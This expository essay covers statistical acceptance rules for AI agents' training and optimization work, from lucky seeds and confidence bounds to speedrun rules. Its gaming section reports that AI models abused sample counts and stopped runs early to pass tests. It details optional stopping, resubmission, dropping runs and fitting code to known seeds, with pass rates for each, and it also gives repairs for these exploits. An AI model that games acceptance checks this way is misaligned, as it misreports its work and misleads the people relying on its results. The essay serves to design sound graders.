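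A training script with a lucky seed reproduces its gain only if nobody changes anything. Someone who plans to run the script unchanged doesn't need it, because every run produces the same model and they could keep the first one. People usually want a script so that they can use it on new data, a larger network or a different number of processors. Any of these changes produces a new random result, so the seed is no longer lucky. A simple test is to run the script several times, changing only the seed. If the gain disappears, it was specific to the model that the original seed produced.

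A fixed seed is fine if the agent chose it before seeing any results. *Three-Phase Transformer* used seed 42 for its main result and later found that it was the worst of five, so the published figure was slightly too pessimistic. Switching from 42 to 137 because 137 scored better is selection, even though the script looks the same as if 137 had been chosen in advance. An agent that delivers a selected seed should report how many seeds it tried and their average score.

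#### Retrained models and designed starting points

Some people want a model now and will also retrain it every month. The agent can fairly give them its best model, but next month's will probably be average, so they need to know both the chosen model's loss on separate data and the training recipe's average loss across seeds.

Changes to the initial weights can also be hard to classify. In the May 2026 speedrun, an early recipe by Claude Code set the scale of some initial weights to 0.7, which Prime Intellect lists among the recipe's ingredients. This change is part of the recipe because the individual weights were still random, so anyone can draw new ones and check whether the smaller scale helps. If an agent instead delivered a file with one particular set of random weights that had trained well, nobody could redraw them, and the file would amount to a lucky seed. Similarly, a rule for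 ordering the data, such as putting short texts first, is part of the recipe, but one lucky shuffle isn't.

#### Ranking the agents themselves

The results of whole research projects by AI agents also vary from run to run. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the most promising one. Each record passed a separate check, so the training recipes these runs found are real. But ranking the models by their best runs is like ranking recipes by their best seeds, because each research project is only one draw from the results a model could produce.

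The company discloses this and reports that two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If the results are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than the model's average. Claude Fable 5's lead of 194 steps over Claude Opus 5 was far larger than this. Opus 5 led the next model, Kimi K3, by ten steps, and another three runs of each could easily reverse that.

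## Error bars, confidence bounds and the burden of proof

An average of a few runs still has an error, so even an agent that honestly averages all its runs can wrongly pass or fail a threshold. People often add a condition about statistical significance to deal with this. A result is significantly below a target at the 5% level if work exactly at the target would give a result that low at most 5% of the time. "Significantly above" is defined the same way for high results.

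A pass rule based on statistical significance can be lenient, accepting the work unless its result is significantly below the target, or strict, accepting it only if its result is significantly above the target. The two rules sound alike, but only the lenient one passes work when the runs are too few or too noisy to show whether it is above or below the target.

The table applies both rules to the running example, with a target of 2.0, a 5% level and a known standard deviation of 0.06. It shows the chance of acceptance for code with a true speedup of 1.95, which should fail, and for code at 2.05, which should pass.

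| Runs averaged | 1.95 code, lenient rule | 1.95 code, strict rule | 2.05 code, lenient rule | 2.05 code, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 42% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.001% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 30 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

An agent with the 1.95 code does best under the lenient rule by measuring once and stopping, since every further run makes the shortfall more likely to show. The strict rule gives an agent with the 2.05 code a reason to keep measuring. It also puts the burden of proof on the agent, which usually makes sense because the agent controls how many runs it makes and how carefully.

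### A ban on slowdowns

People can easily write a lenient rule by accident in a side condition. Suppose a person asks an agent to add a feature without making the program slower. The test script times the old and new versions and rejects the change if it finds a significant slowdown at the 5% level. The true slowdown is 3%, and a single measurement of it has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

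With three runs, the standard error is 2.9%. The script rejects the change only if the measured slowdown exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 4.7%, so the change passes about 73% of the time. With 30 runs, the cutoff falls to 1.5%, and the change passes about 5% of the time.

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. If the script estimates it from the same three runs, the cutoff must be higher to allow for the extra uncertainty, and the change gets through about 82% of the time. More noise also helps the agent: with a standard deviation of 10%, the change gets through half the time even with 30 runs. An agent can therefore pass without selecting any results, by timing the program only a few times or on a busy machine, and then truthfully report that it found no significant slowdown.

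Such a test still has some use, since three runs would catch a 20% slowdown nearly every time. But people can mistake "no significant slowdown" for "no slowdown".

To reverse the burden of proof, the person has to set a margin, the largest slowdown they would tolerate, such as 2%. With no margin, the runs would have to show that the new version is no slower at all, and a change with no effect on speed would pass only 5% of the time, however many runs the agent made. With a margin, the script accepts the change only if the runs show, at the 5% level, that the slowdown is smaller than the margin. Medical researchers use the same design, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

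With a 2% margin, the 3% slowdown passes about 2% of the time with three runs and 0.3% with 30. A harmless change passes 17% of the time with three runs and 71% with 30, and it needs 54 runs for a 90% chance of passing. Few or noisy runs now make the agent less likely to pass when its work is fine.

A smaller margin requires more computing time, since halving it to 1% raises the number of runs from 54 to more than 200. A large margin can let slowdowns accumulate. Ten changes that each slow the program by 1.5% are all within the 2% margin, but together they slow it by 16%. The script can prevent this by always comparing new versions with the original program instead of the previous version.

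### The lower confidence bound

For a target that the work has to exceed, a common way to write the strict rule is with a lower confidence bound. This is a value computed from the runs that lies above the true value only with a small stated probability, here 5%. The script accepts the work if the bound is at or above the threshold. The usual formula is

lower bound = mean − t·s/√n

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and s/√n is the standard error. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the stated probability and the number of runs. It is large when there are very few runs, because s is then a poor estimate. For a loss, where lower is better, the script adds the same term to the mean and checks that this upper bound is at or below the threshold.

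Suppose ten runs of a program average 2.04 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is 0.019 and t is 1.83, so the bound is 2.005 and the program passes. If the average were 2.03, the bound would be 1.995 and the program would fail. The average it needs depends heavily on the number of runs:

| Runs | t | Average speedup needed if s = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.31 | 2.268 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 2.101 |
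| 5 | 2.13 | 2.057 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 2.035 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 2.019 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 2.010 |

With ten runs, the 1.95 code passes about once in 100,000 attempts. The 2.05 code passes about 84% of the time if the standard deviation is known, and a little under 80% if the script has to estimate it. The number of runs that gives good work a 90% chance of passing is roughly

n = (2.93 × standard deviation / gap)²

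The gap is the distance between the true value and the threshold, and 2.93 is the sum of 1.645 (for the 5% level) and 1.28 (for the 90% chance). The 2.05 code therefore needs 13 runs. Code at 2.025, with half the gap, needs about 50. At the 1% level, 2.93 becomes 3.61, and the 2.05 code needs 19 runs.

#### What the bound costs good work

Code with a true speedup of 2.01 does what the person asked, but it passes only 13% of the time with ten runs and would need about 300 runs for a 90% chance of passing. An agent could fairly complain that the person asked for 2.0 and the script requires a higher speedup.

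In many tasks the agent can respond to the strict rule by improving the program. With ten runs, a program with a true speedup of 2.056 has a 90% chance of passing, so the rule raises the practical target by about 3%. When improvement is difficult, the person can state both the speedup they want, say 2.0, and the lowest they would accept, say 1.95. If the script then requires the lower confidence bound to be at least 1.95, code at exactly 2.0 passes 84% of the time with ten runs, and code at 1.95 passes 5% of the time. Whether it is worse to accept code that is too slow or reject code that is fast enough depends on the task. Someone about to halve their servers has more reason to want proof than someone trying out a faster build script.

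The burden of proof hardly matters when the gains are large. In vineeth98's LoRA speedrun, someone cut the record from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds within three days, and three runs are plenty to establish a gap that large.

One unusually good run can also lower the bound. If nine runs give 2.04 and a tenth gives 2.60, the average rises to 2.096, but the standard deviation rises to 0.177 and the bound falls to 1.994, so the program fails because of its best run. The formula assumes roughly normal noise, and a result like 2.60 suggests that something went wrong with the measurement. The formula also assumes independent runs, so an error that all the runs share would shift the bound too.

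#### Searching and proving

An agent that demanded this much proof for every edit would make little progress. In the timed speedrun, a ten-step gain corresponds to about 0.00125 in loss. With a standard deviation of 0.0014 and separate seeds, an agent would need about 22 runs of each recipe for a 90% chance of confirming that gain at the 5% level.

Prime Intellect found that weaker models discarded small gains that did not clear the bar on their own, while stronger models kept them provisionally. After each merge, the stronger models removed components one at a time to see which still helped, and they retested ideas that had failed under an older recipe. One late retest by Claude Fable 5 was worth 31 steps. A loose standard does little harm during the search if the finished recipe has to meet a strict one on new runs.

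### Other acceptance rules

A person could also require that the average meet the target, that it exceed the target by a fixed amount, or that a certain share of runs succeed. The table compares these rules for ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Rule for ten runs | 1.95 code passes | 2.00 code passes | 2.05 code passes | True speedup needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at least 2.0 | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% | 2.02 |
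| Average at least 2.03 | 0.001% | 6% | 85% | 2.05 |
| Lower 95% bound at least 2.0, standard deviation known | 0.001% | 5% | 84% | 2.06 |
| At least nine runs reach 2.0 | under 0.001% | 1% | 37% | 2.10 |
| Every run reaches 2.0 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.14 |

A plain average gives equal weight to accepting work just below the threshold and rejecting work just above it, which is reasonable when the two errors do about equal harm. But an agent whose code falls slightly short has no reason to make more runs, because they lower its chance of passing. Code at 1.99 passes 43% of the time with one run and 30% with ten.

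A fixed margin works almost exactly like the confidence bound as long as the number of runs and the noise match what the person assumed. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.12, code at exactly 2.0 reaches an average of 2.03 about 21% of the time instead of 6%. The confidence bound adjusts to the extra noise because its formula includes s.

A rule that every run must pass measures consistency as well as speed, so good code fails more often as the number of runs grows. The 2.05 code passes 51% of the time with three runs and 10% with ten. The rule is therefore poor for judging an average, but it suits a hard limit such as the five-second deadline or the spacecraft's safety zone. Even then, an agent needs 299 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs stay within the limit.

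A quantile rule suits someone who can tolerate an occasional slow run. If 90% of all future runs must reach 2.0, the tenth percentile must be at least 2.0, which requires a true average of about 2.077 with this noise. Passing at least nine of ten trial runs is only weak evidence that the code meets this rule, since code with a true success rate of 80% does so 38% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure, or more runs if a few failures are allowed. Requiring a median of 2.0 is also a quantile rule, but only half of the runs must reach 2.0.

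A cap on the variance can't replace any of these rules, because a program that always gives 1.80 meets it. But it can stop an agent from benefiting from noise under a lenient rule or a fixed margin. The cap needs slack, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With a cap of 0.08 on the measured standard deviation, code with a true value of 0.06 fails about 7% of the time, and code with a true value of 0.12 passes about 9% of the time.

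### The speedrun's significance rule

Jordan's rules for the nanoGPT speedrun put the burden of proof on the entrant, who must supply enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28. The p-value is the chance that a recipe whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28 would give results at least as favorable as the ones submitted. A recipe exactly at the threshold would therefore pass about 1% of the time.

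In the record attempt that djdumpling describes, for example, the first version of the team's change to the attention layers averaged 3.28155, and every seed missed the 3.28 target. After the team let the model learn how strongly to apply the change in each part of the network, ten runs averaged 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error is 0.00033, which puts the average about four standard errors below the target (p = 0.0014). Eleven runs on the rented machine averaged 3.27890 with a standard deviation of 0.00118 (p ≈ 0.006), so the recipe would have passed there too.

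The post also gives 0.0014 as the p-value for the difference in loss between the new recipe and the old record, probably by mistake. The two recipes' averages and standard deviations give a one-sided p-value of about 0.10 for that difference. The entry doesn't depend on the difference, because a new record has to stay below 3.28 in less time and doesn't need a lower loss than its predecessor. But anyone checking an agent's report should find out which comparison a p-value refers to.

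The old record would not have passed on the team's ten runs of it. Their average loss was only 1.3 standard errors below 3.28, which gives a p-value above 0.1. Getting below 0.01 would take about 36 runs with the same average and spread. The record could still be valid, because the team used H200 processors instead of the official H100s, and a true loss slightly below 3.28 takes many runs to prove.

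Thirty-six runs of 80 seconds take 48 minutes, so the proof is practical on this track. The speedrun also has a track for a model with 350 million weights, with a target loss of 2.92 and the same significance rule. The April 2025 record on that track was 24.5 minutes, so even ten runs at that speed take about four hours.

#### Versions of the rule for agents

For its August 2026 study, Prime Intellect replaced the p-value with a fixed number of runs and a fixed margin. The acceptance script trains the recipe eight times, and the average loss has to beat 3.27859 instead of 3.28. The company puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. A misleadingly small standard deviation in the eight runs doesn't help the agent, because the script doesn't use it.

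The margin is right only for recipes with about that much noise. When djdumpling's team tried changing the sequence length during training, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, although the post says this may reflect too few runs. If a recipe with that much noise had a true loss of exactly 3.28, it would pass the eight-run check about 4% of the time, instead of the intended 0.1%.

The stricter check also requires more training from honest entrants. The public leaderboard accepts the study's starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's check. Part of this gap may come from fixing the number of runs at eight. A recipe with a loss slightly below 3.28 can meet the speedrun's rule if the entrant makes enough runs, but with only eight, it needs more training to lower its loss.

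*Leaderboard*, a shared file of results and rules for several agents working on the steps track, sets a margin that depends on the number of runs. A single run must score below 3.275. For n runs, the printed formula requires (3.28 − average)/√n to be less than 0.005. This is almost certainly a misprint, because an average of 3.30 would pass while a single run at 3.27 would fail. Multiplying by √n and requiring the result to exceed 0.005 would fit the single-run rule. Four runs would then need an average below 3.2775, and 25 runs would need one below 3.279.

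With a standard deviation of 0.0014, the corrected formula would require an average about 3.6 standard errors below 3.28, whatever the number of runs. A recipe exactly at the threshold would pass less than once in 5,000 attempts. But an agent that followed the printed formula could, in good faith, record a failing recipe as passing.

### Parameter Golf's margin over the old record

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which people trained a language model for at most ten minutes on eight H100s and tried to get the lowest loss on unseen text. The weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. Each new entry had to beat the current record rather than reach a fixed loss. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents.

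According to the documentation page *record submissions*, an entry had to show at p < 0.01 that it improved on the record by at least 0.005 nats. Nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, as is the speedrun's 3.28 loss. An improvement smaller than 0.005 nats didn't count, no matter how many runs supported it.

The contest received more than 2,000 submissions. If all of them had only equaled the current record, a test at p < 0.01 without a margin would have accepted about 20 by luck. With the 0.005 margin, and noise like the speedrun's, it would have accepted practically none, because the margin is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of a single run in the speedrun. The margin also prevents a series of small, lucky differences from advancing the record.

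An entry whose true improvement over the record was exactly 0.005 would pass only about 1% of the time. If the standard deviation was 0.0014 and the old record's score was treated as exact, an entrant with ten runs needed a true improvement of about 0.0066 to have a 90% chance of passing. A comparison that allowed for error in the old record's score would require a larger improvement.

This rule penalizes small but real improvements. Five changes that each lower the loss by 0.002 may together lower it by 0.010, but none can set a record alone, so someone has to combine them. One entry that OpenAI singles out merged improvements from at least two earlier submissions, then made the model deeper. OpenAI also reports that many submissions were small changes to existing top scorers. Rewarding the person who combines the changes may be acceptable in a contest, but the same margin would be a bad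 way for an agent working alone to decide which edits to keep.

On the documentation page, OpenAI promised only to verify top entries over time. It later said that it had reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each had beaten the record when submitted.

### Records 22 to 25

Both contests waive the requirement for statistical evidence for entries that speed up the computation without changing the machine learning. The reasoning is that a faster program performing the same training should reach the same loss, so repeating the test would waste computing time. In 2025, this waiver let through four speedrun records that probably all missed the target.

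Records 22 to 24 made the processors more efficient at exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine each weight adjustment. Record 25 used a newer version of PyTorch. The four records together cut the time from 3.014 minutes to 2.896, and because they changed only systems code, none had to pass the loss test. The holder of record 24 later ran statistical tests anyway. Jordan learned from these tests that records 23 and 24, and very likely 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281.

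A recipe whose mean loss is 0.001 above 3.28 is hard to notice, since it still gets below 3.28 on about one run in four. But at the rate in djdumpling's data, reducing the loss by 0.001 takes about eight more steps out of 1,440, which would be roughly one second of a three-minute run. If the rate was similar in 2025, removing the excess would have taken slightly more time than record 23 or record 24 saved over its predecessor.

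Jordan acknowledged that strictly following the rules would mean rejecting the records, but he kept them because he thought the extra loss was most likely his own fault and would probably be easy to fix. Before record 22, he had re-timed record 21 with a newer version of PyTorch. He had also changed the constants used to convert the model's output layer to an 8-bit number format, expecting a small improvement. Reverting those constants would probably have brought all four records back within the rules. Record 26, which changed the training itself, brought the loss below 3.28 again.

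His decision seems fair to the entrants. If his explanation is right, the re-timed version of record 21 had the same excess loss, so the four records' gains over it came from faster code. But he calls the explanation only the most likely one, and the records still missed the threshold that defines the contest.

A non-inferiority test against the previous record would replace the waiver with little compute. Suppose the entrant has to show at the 5% level that a systems change raises the loss by less than 0.001. If the old and new code run on shared seeds and their losses have a correlation of 0.9, a harmless change has a 90% chance of passing with about four pairs of runs. With separate seeds, the same chance would take about 34 runs of each version.

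The paired test would have missed the problem in 2025, though, because the fault was probably already in the re-timed baseline. Each new record would have matched its predecessor, and all of them would have stayed at 3.281. Catching the fault requires a test against the threshold, including after the maintainer's own changes. A recipe with a true loss of 3.279 needs about 26 runs for a 90% chance of passing at p < 0.01, which takes 78 minutes at three minutes per run. The organizer could require the paired test for every systems change and run the threshold test once every few records.

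It can also be hard to tell from the code whether a change affects the machine learning. METR reports that Station, an AI system that contributed to a later record, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window. People had missed this for months. Two of the four records that METR credits jointly to AI agents improved kernels, which is the kind of work the waiver is meant for. Agents are therefore already submitting changes for which the rules may require no evidence about the loss.

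## How statistical criteria are gamed and repaired

A test at p < 0.01 has a 1% chance of passing a recipe exactly at the threshold, but only if the number of runs is set beforehand and the entrant tries once. Jordan's rule for the timed speedrun imposes neither condition. It requires "enough run logs" to reach p < 0.01, so an entrant can keep adding runs, start again with a new set, or choose which logs to post. All three raise the chance of a false pass without changing the formula.

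### Adding runs until the test passes

Optional stopping means adding runs until a statistical test happens to pass. An agent that tests its results after every run gets a new chance each time, because the average drifts up and down as results come in. Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how fast the errors build up in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Their classic figures are for normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, tested at the 5% level after each new observation:

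| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

These rates include errors in both directions. Only errors in the agent's favor help it pass, and those are about half, so ten tests give it a nearly 10% chance of passing by error, compared with 2.5% for one test. The chance grows slowly because each test reuses most of the earlier data, but it never levels off. If the work is exactly at the threshold and the agent can keep testing indefinitely, it will eventually pass.

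How much an agent gains by choosing when to stop depends on the rule and on how far its work falls short. In the running example, the rule might require only an average speedup of at least 2.0. With ten runs fixed in advance, the 1.95 code passes 0.4% of the time. If the agent may stop as soon as the running average reaches 2.0, the chance is about 27%, most of it from the first run. For code at 1.99, being allowed to stop early raises the chance from 30% to 79%. Under a strict rule based on the lower confidence bound, the 1.95 code has only about a 1% chance of ever passing, because further runs tend to pull the average back toward 1.95.

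Optional stopping can also happen inside a single training run. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes agents working on the steps track of the speedrun with an evaluator that ends each run as soon as the validation loss reaches 3.28. A brief favorable fluctuation therefore counts as success, and more frequent checks are more likely to catch one. After the search, the researchers test the chosen optimizer on two held-out seeds and report the average number of steps. This guards against choosing an optimizer because of a lucky seed, but a fluctuation can still end the held-out runs early. The same evaluator also scored the baseline, at 3,325 steps, so this bias affects comparisons within the study less than comparisons with the public leaderboard.

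### Submitting again after a failure

An agent can also submit again with new runs after failing a test. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, 14 independent attempts give it a better than even chance of at least one.

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier*, call exploiting measurement noise to pass a threshold "luck-fishing". They study how to pay people and AI agents in open contests where each accepted improvement becomes the new baseline. If the check compares one run of the candidate with one run of the current best and requires no margin, it should accept a useless change half the time. When they tested this on a small model, the check accepted a version with a renamed variable 8 times in 20.

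In the LoRA speedrun, vineeth98 limits each version of the code to one verification, but renaming a variable would get around this limit because it creates a new version. Jain and Linares's system has the same gap. It rejects any configuration the agent has already tried but treats learning rates of 0.00100 and 0.00101 as different configurations. A grader can't easily tell whether two versions differ in substance, so limiting the number of attempts is simpler than looking for duplicates.

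ECDSA.Fail, a contest to optimize a circuit, tests each submission on 9,024 inputs derived from the submitted file. The file contains a number that entrants can change without changing the circuit. Each new number produces new test inputs, so entrants can reroll the number on their own machines until they find favorable inputs, then submit. According to Zanolini and Le, 19 of 400 accepted submissions were rerolls of this kind. They recommend drawing the inputs after submission, from a random source that entrants can't influence.

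### Leaving out bad runs

Dropping bad runs can easily defeat a strict test. Suppose a recipe's true loss is exactly at the 3.28 threshold, and an entrant makes 20 runs but posts only the best ten. The posted runs have a better average and vary less than the full 20, so they reach p < 0.01 roughly 80% of the time instead of 1%.

Many people drop a run that looks broken, though few drop half their runs. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes a training run whose validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps before recovering. The researchers defined a run as diverged if its loss, after step 500, exceeded 1.5 times its best earlier value, and reported the first run that had not diverged for each seed. They disclose that they wrote this rule after seeing the bad run's test scores. The exact cutoff hardly matters here, since the bad run reached 4.8 times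 its earlier best and the highest ratio they give for any other model is 1.15. If the bad run were less extreme, an agent could choose a cutoff that excludes it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) excluded badly trained models before measuring the outcome, which was how easily a person can read a model's internal workings. The study trained eight models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Three trained badly, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five were between 19.0 and 19.7. The study excluded those three based on their perplexity, but its table still includes all eight.

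Excluding the failed runs is fair in a study of readability, but it would be misleading in a claim about the training recipe, because someone who uses the recipe should expect failures too. If the task were to reach an average perplexity below 20, the five good runs would pass, but all eight together would fail, with an average of at least 22.5.

### Eight runs and a frozen script

Prime Intellect designed the acceptance rule for its August 2026 study after models found ways around an earlier one. The company says models would "abuse the number of samples to pass the statistical test" and also stop runs much too early. It doesn't say which models did this or how often.

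In the eight-run check that replaced the earlier rule, a single command runs the training recipe on fixed seeds and writes a log with the exact source code and all eight losses. A script that the agent can't edit then compares the average loss with the threshold of 3.27859. The agent no longer decides how many runs to make or which of them count.

A normally distributed average falls at least 3.09 standard errors below its true value once in a thousand times. The company's one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, with a bar 0.00141 below 3.28, therefore holds only if single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

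*Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports similar standard deviations on the same track, 0.00134 for ten public runs of the baseline recipe and 0.00100 for eight runs with a new optimizer. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 700 attempts with the first value and once in 30,000 with the second.

#### The public contest's rule

Prime Intellect describes its bar as close to the statistical rule of the public contest. The published figures suggest that the public rule is

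(3.28 − mean) · √n ≥ 0.004

With eight runs, the rule requires an average of at most 3.27859, which is exactly the company's bar. The ten public baseline runs average 3.27866, which gives 0.0042 and passes the 0.004 threshold. In May 2026, a monitoring agent listed the best results of Claude Code and Codex with "margins" of 0.00439, 0.00422 and 0.00446, all slightly above 0.004. This is an inference from the numbers, and one set of agents worked with a stricter version of the rule, as *Leaderboard* uses 0.005.

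If this is the rule, entrants can choose n, the number of runs, and can raise their chance of passing by deciding when to stop as results come in. With a standard deviation of 0.0013, a recipe whose true mean is exactly 3.28 passes about 0.1% of the time for any n fixed in advance. If an agent checks after every run and may continue up to 31 runs, the chance rises to roughly 1%.

The monitoring agent's table shows how hard it is to tell from a result whether this happened. It lists 31 runs for a Claude Code result, a number that could have been planned in advance or could be the point where the test first passed. For one Codex result, it lists "8/12" without explanation. If this meant the best eight of 12 runs, a recipe at exactly 3.28 would pass about 3% of the time. If the other four runs hadn't finished, nothing may be wrong.

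Fixing n can make honest entrants fail even when their recipe's true loss is below the target. If the margin follows the formula above, Claude Code's 31 runs averaged 3.27921, more than three standard errors below the target. That would be strong evidence if the agent had planned 31 runs, but a recipe with that true loss would pass the eight-run check only about 9% of the time. The baseline's average of 3.27866 also narrowly misses the eight-run bar, which is consistent with the 40 extra steps it needed in Prime Intellect's study.

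#### What luck can still do

The one-in-a-thousand false-pass rate applies to each candidate. If an agent submits a hundred independent candidates, each with a true loss of exactly 3.28, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Candidates with a true loss above 3.28 pass much less often.

Passing by luck would save little training here. A recipe needs a true loss of about 3.278 for a 90% chance of passing the check, so a recipe that passes by luck with a true loss of 3.28 saves only the training needed to lower the loss by 0.002. That is about 36 steps, if a given percentage of extra training lowers the loss as much as it does on the timed track. Claude Fable 5's total improvement was 564 steps. The company also had a separate language model audit every run hourly, and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports found no cheating.

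Rare false passes would matter more if people used the contest to train models. Bakouch (2026) proposes this in *the era of (auto) research*, with a positive reward for beating the record and a zero or negative reward otherwise. Suppose one candidate in 500 is a real improvement and the rest sit at the threshold, where one in a thousand passes by luck. About a third of the positive rewards would then go to candidates that passed by luck, and training could teach a model to submit as many candidates as possible.

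### Fitting the work to known seeds

Fixed seeds stop an agent from choosing a lucky seed. They also make resubmitting an unchanged recipe nearly pointless, since only small rounding noise varies between runs. But an agent that knows how its recipe performs on those seeds can keep changing the code until the eight results come out well. Adding a line that draws one unused random number is enough to change the results.

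Getting a false pass this way takes a lot of compute. Each such change gives a recipe at exactly 3.28 another one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so an agent would need about 1,000 changes, or 8,000 runs, on average. Bakouch gives a range of 15 to 20 minutes per run, so this would take at least 80 days on one machine.

Tailoring the recipe to each seed would take far less compute. Prime Intellect published code from one agent that chooses the settings based on a run's number within the batch. The agent used this to search efficiently, testing four settings twice each with a single eight-run command. In a record submission, the same technique could give each of the eight known seeds whichever setting happened to suit it best.

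Suppose an agent tries five versions of a recipe on each seed, for 40 runs in total, and the versions all have a true loss of 3.28 and unrelated results. If it submits code that uses the best version for each seed, the average loss will be about 3.2785, and the submission will pass about 60% of the time. Prime Intellect reports no record that used this method, which would be visible in the source code preserved in the log. But an automatic check that only compares the average with 3.27859 would accept it, so the grader should also stop the recipe from reading the seed or the run number.

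Known seeds are much less of a problem when nobody tunes the work to them. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests people's and models' intuition about which of three small training programs will perform best. It runs every program on seeds 0 to 9 and keeps a question only if the winner's worst run beats both rivals' best runs. Three equally good programs would meet this condition by chance about once in ten million tries. *ArchitectureIQ* still describes stable results on ten seeds as "not a guarantee over all possible training randomness". The one-in-ten-million figure would no longer hold if an agent could revise one program after seeing its ten results.

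### Fixed runs, error budgets and confidence sequences

The simplest repair is for the grader to make a fixed number of runs itself and count all of them. This prevents optional stopping and selective posting, but it takes the grader time. At 15 to 20 minutes each, eight runs in sequence take between two hours and two hours 40 minutes. The grader also has to choose n before knowing how close the work is to the threshold, so it will make more runs than it needs for excellent work and too few to prove a narrow success.

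#### Dividing the error over several attempts

An error budget limits the total chance of a false pass over all attempts. If the budget is 5% for ten attempts, each attempt gets 0.5%. The total can't exceed 5% even if the attempts are correlated, because the chance of at least one false pass is never more than the sum of the chances for each attempt.

Dividing the 5% level equally among a hundred attempts requires only about 2.4 times as many runs per attempt as making a single attempt at 5%. With one attempt, the 2.05 code needs 13 runs for a 90% chance of passing the lower confidence bound. It needs 22 runs per attempt with ten attempts at 0.5% each, and 31 with a hundred attempts at 0.05% each.

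The person doesn't have to set a maximum number of attempts. For example, attempt k can get the total divided by k(k + 1), so the first gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the total. The tenth attempt gets 0.045%, and a good program needs about 31 runs to pass it.

The budget works only if it covers every attempt at the same task. If each new session or copy of an agent starts with a full budget, an agent can get around the limit by starting more of either. In an open contest, entrants can get around it by registering under several names.

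Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for each submission instead. Suppose a contest pays $100 for each percentage point of improvement that it measures on fresh runs, and never takes money back. If the measured difference has a standard deviation of two points, an accepted but useless change earns about $80 on average. The check accepts such a change half the time, so a $40 fee per submission removes the expected profit. But the entrant's code affects the noise, and a noisier program would make that fee too low. In Zanolini and Le's simulations, the prize pot ended below zero in 35–42% of contests.

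#### Checking after every run

Researchers who want to look at results early can plan for it by using a stricter threshold at each look. With five evenly spaced looks, testing at the 1.6% level each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, instead of the 14% that five tests at the 5% level would give.

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of bounds, one after each run, and the chance that *any* of them is ever on the wrong side of the true value is at most the stated probability. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. For normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, one such sequence at the 5% level is, to a close approximation,

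lower bound = mean − σ √((n + 3) · ln(100(n + 3)/3)) / n

The 100 comes from the 5% level. The 3 is a constant that the person chooses before the first run, and it determines where the bound is tightest. Here it is set for about 20 runs. The price of being able to stop at any time is that the work needs a higher average:

| Runs | Average speedup needed if n is fixed | Average speedup needed with the confidence sequence |
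|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.044 | 2.080 |
| 10 | 2.031 | 2.053 |
| 20 | 2.022 | 2.037 |
| 30 | 2.018 | 2.030 |
| 100 | 2.010 | 2.017 |

These figures again use a standard deviation of 0.06. The 2.05 code passes within 11 runs about half the time and within 24 runs at least 90% of the time, while a fixed plan needs 13 runs to reach the same 90%. Code at 2.10 typically passes after about four runs. The method is useful when runs take a lot of time or compute and the work may be far above the threshold.

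A confidence sequence protects only against looking at the results early. The agent still has to include every run, and if it abandons a bad sequence and starts again, the new sequence counts as another attempt and needs its own share of the error budget. When the standard deviation is unknown, the grader also needs a more complicated and somewhat wider confidence sequence.

### Confirmation runs on hidden seeds

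A confirmation run is a new measurement made after the work is frozen, and it alone decides acceptance. It is the most effective protection against selection during the search, because earlier results don't count toward the decision. The agent can explore freely and doesn't have to report every look at its data for the final test to be valid.

The grader has to draw the seeds only after the agent has submitted its code and the grader has stored an exact copy. If the agent knew the seeds earlier, it could fit the code to them. The grader also has to draw new seeds for each attempt and return little more than a pass or fail, since eight separate losses on reused seeds would help the agent fit its next version.

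Each additional confirmation run gives an agent another chance to pass by luck. If its work is exactly at the threshold and it gets 100 confirmation runs, each tested at the 5% level, it will almost certainly pass at least one. The grader therefore has to combine confirmation runs with an error budget that limits the total chance of a false pass.

#### The credibility layer for spacecraft controllers

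Jain and Linares built such a confirmation into their research system, in what they call a credibility layer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for good training configurations for two spacecraft controllers, one for flying to a meeting point and one for docking without entering a forbidden zone. When a search ended, the system retrained each of the few best configurations on seeds it had not used to measure the noise or to find the configuration.

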